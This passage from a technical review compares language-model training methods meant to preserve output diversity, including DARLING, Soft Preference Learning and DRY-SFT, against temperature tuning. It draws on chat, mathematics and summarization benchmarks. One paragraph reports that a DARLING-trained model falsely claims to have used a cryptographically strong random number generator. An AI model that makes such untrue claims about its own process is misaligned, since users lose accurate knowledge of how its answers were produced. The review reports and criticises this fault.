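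The comparison is unequal in ways that could favour either side. Only the original model had its temperature tuned, and DRY-SFT might do better at a setting other than 0.8. But DRY-SFT also trained on the problems it was tested on, although without their answers. When Fithian and colleagues trained it on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, pass@100 rose by 6.8 points, from 88.8% to 95.6%. Tuning the temperature alone had added 5.9 points on the full set. The advantage on new problems may therefore be smaller than five points, though the two figures come from different sets of problems.

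The best temperature was 2.6. In the junk-token example, plain sampling at 2.6 would choose junk nearly nine times out of ten, so this model's probabilities must be much steeper than the example's, or a filter must have removed most of the tail. A study that tested temperatures only up to 1.2 or 1.5 would have missed the best baseline. Above 2.6, the model's performance dropped sharply, as expected from the example.

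### A case where temperature did more harm than good

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, got a much worse result from a higher temperature. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 120 open-ended requests, sampled up to 64 answers to each, and grouped the answers by meaning. They then chose the most typical answer from the largest group, a form of voting, and GPT-4o mini scored it from 1 to 10.

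At temperature 1, voting improved the score by 0.22 points over a single answer, but the answers varied little. With eight answers per request, the largest group typically contained 97% of them, compared with 38% for the base model. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered the score of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting then recovered 0.17 points, which isn't clearly different from zero. The voted answer at temperature 1.5 was therefore 0.64 points worse than a single answer at temperature 1 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.93).

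Voting is a poor way to measure the value of diversity, however, because it discards unusual answers. Someone who wants to read ten story ideas gains nothing from a procedure that returns only the most typical one. The 0.81-point drop is more relevant because it applies to the individual answers that person would read.

This drop appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that stories and poems improved at the same temperature. Zhang and colleagues used min-p and larger models, while Ahmed and Elafifi did not test min-p. The junk-token example makes min-p's filtering a likely explanation, but the two studies also used different requests and judges. Ahmed and Elafifi tried only one raised temperature, so their result doesn't rule out a useful gain at 1.1 or 1.2. They leave open whether min-p or other methods could add variety without losing quality.

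### What a fair baseline needs

These tests suggest that temperature can often achieve a quarter to a half of the gain from a method that changes the model, and sometimes nearly all of it, although this range comes from only two studies, neither of which tested a preference objective. A comparison that claims more for a new objective should meet at least these conditions:

- **A temperature sweep for every model.** This includes the starting checkpoint, the ordinary DPO or RLHF model, and the new method. The sweep should continue until quality clearly falls, even if that happens well above 1.5.
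- **At least one filter.** The researchers should tune its strength together with the temperature on separate prompts, and give every model the same number of settings to try.
- **Quality and diversity from the same samples.** A win rate measured at temperature 0.6 doesn't describe the answers that earned a distinct count at 1.0.
- **A comparison at equal quality.** The useful figure is how much more diverse the new method is when both models are equally good, with a confidence interval.
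- **More than one β for the ordinary model.** This is the only condition that requires extra training.

The sampling takes little compute compared with the training it would test. Generating ten answers to each of NoveltyBench's 1,100 prompts at eight temperatures would produce 88,000 answers per model. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 320,000 answers, 32 for each of 10,000 prompts, just to build the preference pairs for their general-instruction experiment.

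## Do the gains hold in larger models and on problems with right answers?

Most comparisons between diversity-preserving objectives and ordinary training use models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most measure quality with a judge or a reward model. A method that works on a small model may do little for a large one, and judges can mistake style for quality. Experiments on larger models and on problems with checkable answers address these doubts, but they are far less common.

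### DARLING at 70 billion parameters

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports the main test on a larger model. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with GRPO, GRPO-Unlikeliness and DARLING, using the same number of WildChat prompts and the same reward model as in their 8-billion-parameter experiment.

| Model | Distinct count | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard, creative writing | EQ-Bench rating |
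|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct checkpoint | 2.95 | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1261 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.15 | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1346 |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1531 |

DARLING leads in every column. Its distinct count is 44% above the checkpoint's, so it recovered diversity at this size, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model only kept the diversity its checkpoint had. DARLING's lead over GRPO on AlpacaEval is 7.1 points, similar to the 6.4 before.

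Whether the diversity gain grew or shrank with size depends on the baseline:

| Distinct answers out of ten | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct checkpoint | 5.28 | 2.95 |
| Change under GRPO | −3.20 | −0.64 |
| Change under DARLING | +0.21 | +1.31 |
| DARLING's lead over GRPO | 3.41 | 1.95 |

DARLING's lead over GRPO is smaller at 70 billion parameters because GRPO reduced diversity much less at that size. DARLING's gain over the starting checkpoint is larger, but that checkpoint was much more repetitive than the smaller model's. Even after DARLING, the larger model gives fewer distinct answers than the smaller one gave before this training.

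These two results don't establish a scaling trend. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are separate releases with different post-training, which could account for the gap between the checkpoints. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released alongside the 8B model, would have been a closer match. The researchers also used different batch sizes, 32 prompts for the small model and 64 for the large one. If both models completed the ten passes listed in the paper, the small one received about 3,100 updates and the large one about 1,600. GRPO may have removed less diversity from the larger model simply because that model received fewer updates.

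The researchers varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model too, and DARLING had a better quality-diversity frontier than both GRPO and the checkpoint. Its advantage at this size therefore doesn't come from a badly chosen temperature, at least within the range tested.

The DARLING model's published answers are more varied, but they also have a new fault. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the checkpoint picks 53 in all four answers, while the DARLING model picks 53 twice, 67 once and 73 once. Three of the DARLING model's four answers claim that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, which the model didn't have. Training evidently didn't penalize the false claim enough to stop it.

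Llama 3.3 70B, on which Meta's researchers tested DARLING, is the largest model in any of these comparisons. Meta released it in 2024, so it remains uncertain how much DARLING would help the strongest current models.

### Do rankings of methods change with size?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports that the ranking of training methods can reverse as models grow. Li trained Qwen2.5 instruct models at four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. One method, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and corrects for response length. Among the five methods that train on fixed data, SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7% accuracy) to best at 7 billion (85.8%), while supervised fine-tuning went from best (54.4%) to worst (76.4%).

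Formatting explains much of the reversal. Li's main score counts an answer only if it follows the required format. At 7 billion parameters, a looser rule for finding the answer lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points to 80.9% and raises that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points to 80.3%, so the two are almost level. At 1.5 billion parameters, the choice of rule changed scores by less than 1.4 points, so formatting doesn't explain why SimPO was far behind. In mathematical ability, SimPO therefore caught up with supervised fine-tuning in the larger model but barely passed it.

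Li didn't test any of the diversity-preserving methods or measure diversity, and ran online reinforcement learning only at the two smallest sizes. We therefore can't predict from this study whether DARLING or DivPO would keep its advantage in a larger model. But a 16-point difference between two objectives almost vanished within one model family, which is a good reason to test a method near the model size where it will be used.

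In the same study, the standard deviation across repeated runs of ordinary DPO ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 points for 1.5-billion-parameter models, depending on the experiment. The DARLING paper trained only one chat model for each method and size, so a difference of a point or two there could come from variation between runs rather than from the objective.

### How extra attempts reward variety

On a problem with a right answer, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

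pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct answer. The DARLING paper uses n = 256 for values of k up to 128.

Slocum and colleagues point out that, on any single problem, the model more likely to succeed in one attempt is also more likely to succeed at least once in any larger number of attempts. A less accurate model can overtake a more accurate one only in an average over several problems, because extra attempts help most on problems that a model rarely solves.

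For example, suppose 60% of the problems on a geometry test require a classical proof and 40% require coordinates. A focused model always attempts a classical proof and succeeds half the time when that is the right method. A varied model attempts a classical proof 70% of the time and uses coordinates 30% of the time, but succeeds only 40% of the time when it picks the right method. Its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is therefore 28% if the problem requires a classical proof and 12% if it requires coordinates.

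| Attempts per problem | Focused model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 22% |
| 2 | 45% | 38% |
| 4 | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 60% | 81% |
| 32 | 60% | 99% |

The focused model can never solve more than 60% of the problems. The varied model solves fewer on a single attempt and is worse at carrying out either method, but by the fourth attempt it has solved more than the focused model.

Pass@k is useful only if there is a way to recognize the correct answer among the k attempts, such as running code on tests. It also reflects accuracy as well as diversity, so a model that becomes more accurate on every problem will have a higher pass@k even if its methods are no more varied.

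### Soft Preference Learning on mathematics

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on mathematics as well as chat. They trained a conversation-tuned version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with either DPO or their method, then sampled 128 answers to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH. They rated the difficulty of MATH problems by the dataset's own levels. For GSM8K, they counted the attempts Mistral's instruct model needed to solve each problem, and called a problem hard if the model needed more than 64.

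Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@128, in percent. T is the sampling temperature, and SPL is Soft Preference Learning, whose ratio α/β acts as a sequence-level temperature.

| Problems | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 / 98.8 | 26.4 / 98.5 | 24.3 / 98.4 | 21.9 / 98.2 |
| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 / 85.3 | 6.1 / 80.2 | 5.8 / 81.1 | 5.2 / 74.4 |
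| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 / 48.8 | 1.2 / 54.1 | 1.2 / 58.3 | 0.9 / 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 / 92.8 | 17.0 / 94.5 | 18.0 / 92.6 | 15.1 / 86.1 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 / 69.1 | 3.7 / 62.7 | 3.4 / 62.0 | 3.6 / 67.0 |
| MATH, hard | 0.9 / 28.0 | 0.9 / 30.6 | 0.8 / 29.2 | 0.9 / 31.9 |

Standard DPO is best on easy and medium problems, except that DPO at temperature 1.1 has a small lead on easy MATH problems at 128 attempts. On hard problems with many attempts, Soft Preference Learning does better than both. On hard GSM8K problems, it beats standard DPO by about 10 percentage points and DPO at temperature 1.1 by about 4, and it needs only 84 attempts to match standard DPO's result with 128. On hard MATH problems, it beats standard DPO by about 4 points and DPO at temperature 1.1 by about 1.

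Fewer repeated solutions are probably part of the reason. Slocum and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of standard DPO's 128 solutions to a problem repeated earlier ones. Soft Preference Learning produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

On hard MATH, standard DPO's successes must have come mostly from a minority of the problems. If its chance of success had been 0.86% on every problem, 128 attempts would have solved about 67% of them, but it solved 28%. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 1.2 had nearly the same single-attempt accuracy but solved 32%, so it spread its successes a little more widely.

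But the advantage is fragile. The setting that wins on hard MATH problems is almost 6 points worse than standard DPO on hard GSM8K problems, and a user wouldn't know in advance which setting to choose. The groups are also small, so even if 100 of the 200 problems were hard, a four-point lead would be only four problems. A user who faces problems of every difficulty may gain nothing. With the three difficulty groups weighted equally, Soft Preference Learning's better setting at 128 attempts is 1.7 points ahead of standard DPO on GSM8K and 1.6 points behind on MATH.

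The decoding baseline matters here too. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, which requires no new training, to both methods, the largest gain in the table disappeared. DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems, and Soft Preference Learning did best on hard MATH problems.

### DARLING on competition problems

The DARLING researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems. A program gave each answer a quality score of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. To measure diversity, the researchers trained a new classifier to decide whether two solutions use different strategies. Its training labels came from Llama 3.3 70B rather than from people, and it agreed with that model on 89% of held-out pairs.

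DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, so on problems with right answers, a wrong answer earns nothing, however unusual it is. Multiplying also changes which problems influence training most. Suppose seven of eight answers solve a problem by the same method, and the eighth is wrong and takes a different approach. Each correct answer differs from only one of the seven others, so it earns 1/7. If only one answer is correct and it differs from all the rest, it earns 1. Ordinary GRPO gives a correct answer a reward of 1 in both cases. Compared with GRPO, DARLING therefore gives less weight to problems that a model already solves in one way, and keeps full weight on those it rarely solves.

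They tested the models on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems, and on the 2025 AIME, HMMT and BRUMO competitions, which have 30 problems each. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from the paper's full results.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.4% | 30.5% | 50.2% |
| with GRPO | 23.4% | 36.3% | 53.4% |
| with DARLING | 26.9% | 43.3% | 61.0% |
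| Qwen3-14B-Base | 19.3% | 35.3% | 55.3% |
| with GRPO | 32.2% | 46.1% | 60.0% |
| with DARLING | 36.1% | 51.0% | 70.2% |

DARLING beats GRPO at both model sizes. With one attempt per problem, it leads by 3.5 points on the smaller model and 3.9 on the larger. With 128 attempts, it leads by 7.6 and 10.2 points. The paper's text gives the larger model's single-attempt lead as 1.9 points, but the scores it reports for the four benchmarks give an average lead of 3.9.

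Three quarters of each average comes from 90 problems. On HMMT, for instance, the larger model's pass@128 rose from 34% to 50%, or about five problems. OlympiadBench gives a steadier estimate. With one attempt, DARLING leads GRPO on that benchmark by 3.3 points on the smaller model and 5.8 on the larger. With 128 attempts, it leads by 4.0 and 4.9 points.

On OlympiadBench, a less accurate model overtakes a more accurate one when both get many attempts. After GRPO, the 14-billion-parameter model solves 51.8% of the problems on one attempt, compared with 41.3% for the base model. At 128 attempts, the base model leads by 73.8% to 71.6%. The 4-billion-parameter base model also overtakes its GRPO version, but finishes less than a percentage point ahead. DARLING stays above the base model throughout, reaching 76.4% at 14 billion parameters, so it became more accurate without losing the problems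 that the base model could occasionally solve.

In chat, more than half of DARLING's AlpacaEval gain came from dropping the division by standard deviation. In mathematics, removing the division from ordinary GRPO on the smaller model only moved pass@1 from 23.4% to 23.5% and left pass@128 at 53.4%, so it doesn't explain the gains there. The type of diversity also mattered. Rewarding unusual four-word sequences instead of different strategies lowered pass@1 to 22.5% and raised pass@128 only to 54.5%. The mathematics results are better evidence than the chat experiments that rewarding diversity can improve accuracy.

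A higher temperature might have narrowed DARLING's lead at 128 attempts. The researchers sampled every mathematics model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, settings that suit single-attempt accuracy and suppress variety. GRPO probably had the most to gain from a higher temperature, but the temperature sweep covered only the chat models. On programming problems, Fithian and colleagues found that tuning the original model's temperature achieved about half of their method's gain at 100 attempts. If tuning closed the same share of the gap here, DARLING would still lead by 4 to 5 points, but the papers report no direct measurement. This objection applies less to DARLING's lead on a single attempt.

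### Why does one method lose accuracy while the other gains it?

Soft Preference Learning trains offline, on a fixed set of preference pairs. It flattens the model's distribution without checking whether the answers that become more likely are correct. Suppose two problems each have one right answer and one wrong answer, and the model has an 80% chance of getting the easy one right and a 1% chance of getting the hard one right. With α/β = 1.2, flattening lowers the 80% to 76% and raises the 1% to 2.1%, so on one attempt the loss is bigger than the gain. Over 128 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the easy problem with or without flattening, while its chance of solving the hard one rises from 72% to 94%.

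Real problems have many wrong answers, and if each is rarer than the right one, flattening makes the right answer less likely even on a hard problem. This may explain why Soft Preference Learning didn't raise single-attempt accuracy in either hard group. It seems to raise accuracy on some problems and lower it on others, and over many attempts the gains outweigh the losses.

DARLING trains online, so the model keeps generating new answers and a program checks each one. Training reinforces unusual solutions only when they are correct, so exploration can improve accuracy as well as variety.

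Some of Li's results fit this explanation. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5 billion, it did slightly worse than DPO (32.5% against 34.0%). Li suggests that online training begins to help once a model produces enough correct solutions to learn from.

But online training isn't enough on its own. GRPO is also online, yet it scored below the base model on OlympiadBench at 128 attempts. When Pan and colleagues added an entropy term to online training on mathematics, the reward fell sharply until they applied the term only to correct answers. Checking answers before rewarding their diversity may therefore matter more than generating them online.

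The two experiments also differ in ways unrelated to their objectives. Slocum and colleagues trained on general preferences and compared their method with DPO, whereas the DARLING researchers trained on mathematics and compared theirs with GRPO. Training on mathematics should improve mathematical accuracy under almost any objective. To isolate the effect of online training, researchers would have to train the same starting model on the same problems with each method, and give Soft Preference Learning pairs in which the preferred answer is always correct.

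### Does a change in diversity carry over to other kinds of prompt?

Training on one kind of prompt can make a model more repetitive on others, but this seems to depend on the stage of training. In the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues, training a model to imitate two teachers reduced its diversity on all 15 tasks. The RL-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning alone, kept nearly all of the base model's diversity in creative writing, even though their training didn't reward diversity.

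Reinforcement learning can still cause a large loss of diversity on the kind of task it rewards. In the Instruct lineage, it removed only 5% of the base model's diversity on average, but 37% on GSM8K. A developer who trains only on mathematics may therefore have little reason to expect more repetitive stories, unless the training also includes imitating a narrow set of teachers.

The same three researchers examined a change of subject more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles. They compared several standard objectives, including DPO, PPO and GRPO. They also tried pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model writes summaries of the news articles and the smaller model is trained to prefer these to the human-written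 ones.

Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit posts and 0.24 when DPO followed. With pseudo-labelled news articles, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 under the offline methods, but was 0.22 under PPO and 0.25 under GRPO. The choice of objective therefore mattered, but so did the training data. Using DPO on the original data cut diversity by about half, and changing the data cut what remained by about 70%. The teacher's summaries did help with the new subject, raising the win rate on news articles under DPO from 58% to 79%.

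The pseudo-labelled model seems to have learned the teacher's writing habits along with its skill. About 10% of its summaries followed one stock pattern, opening with a statement of what the article discusses. The teacher used this pattern about as often, while human writers and the model trained on Reddit posts used it in about 0.2% of summaries. The judge didn't penalize the repetition because each summary was fluent on its own.

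These results concern the loss of diversity under standard objectives. There is less evidence on whether the gains from diversity-preserving methods carry over to other kinds of task, but some of it is encouraging. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied solutions to mathematics problems after training on UltraFeedback, although that dataset includes some reasoning tasks. Samuel and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B gave nearly as many distinct answers on NoveltyBench after ReDiPO training on story prompts alone as it did after their main training. However, NoveltyBench also contains creative requests, which overlap with the story prompts.

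DARLING's chat results are a weaker test of transfer because its training prompts and NoveltyBench's both come from WildChat. Its mathematics models, which learned to vary their strategies on problems with a single right answer, could provide a much stronger test, but the paper doesn't report whether they also give more varied answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request to name an animal.
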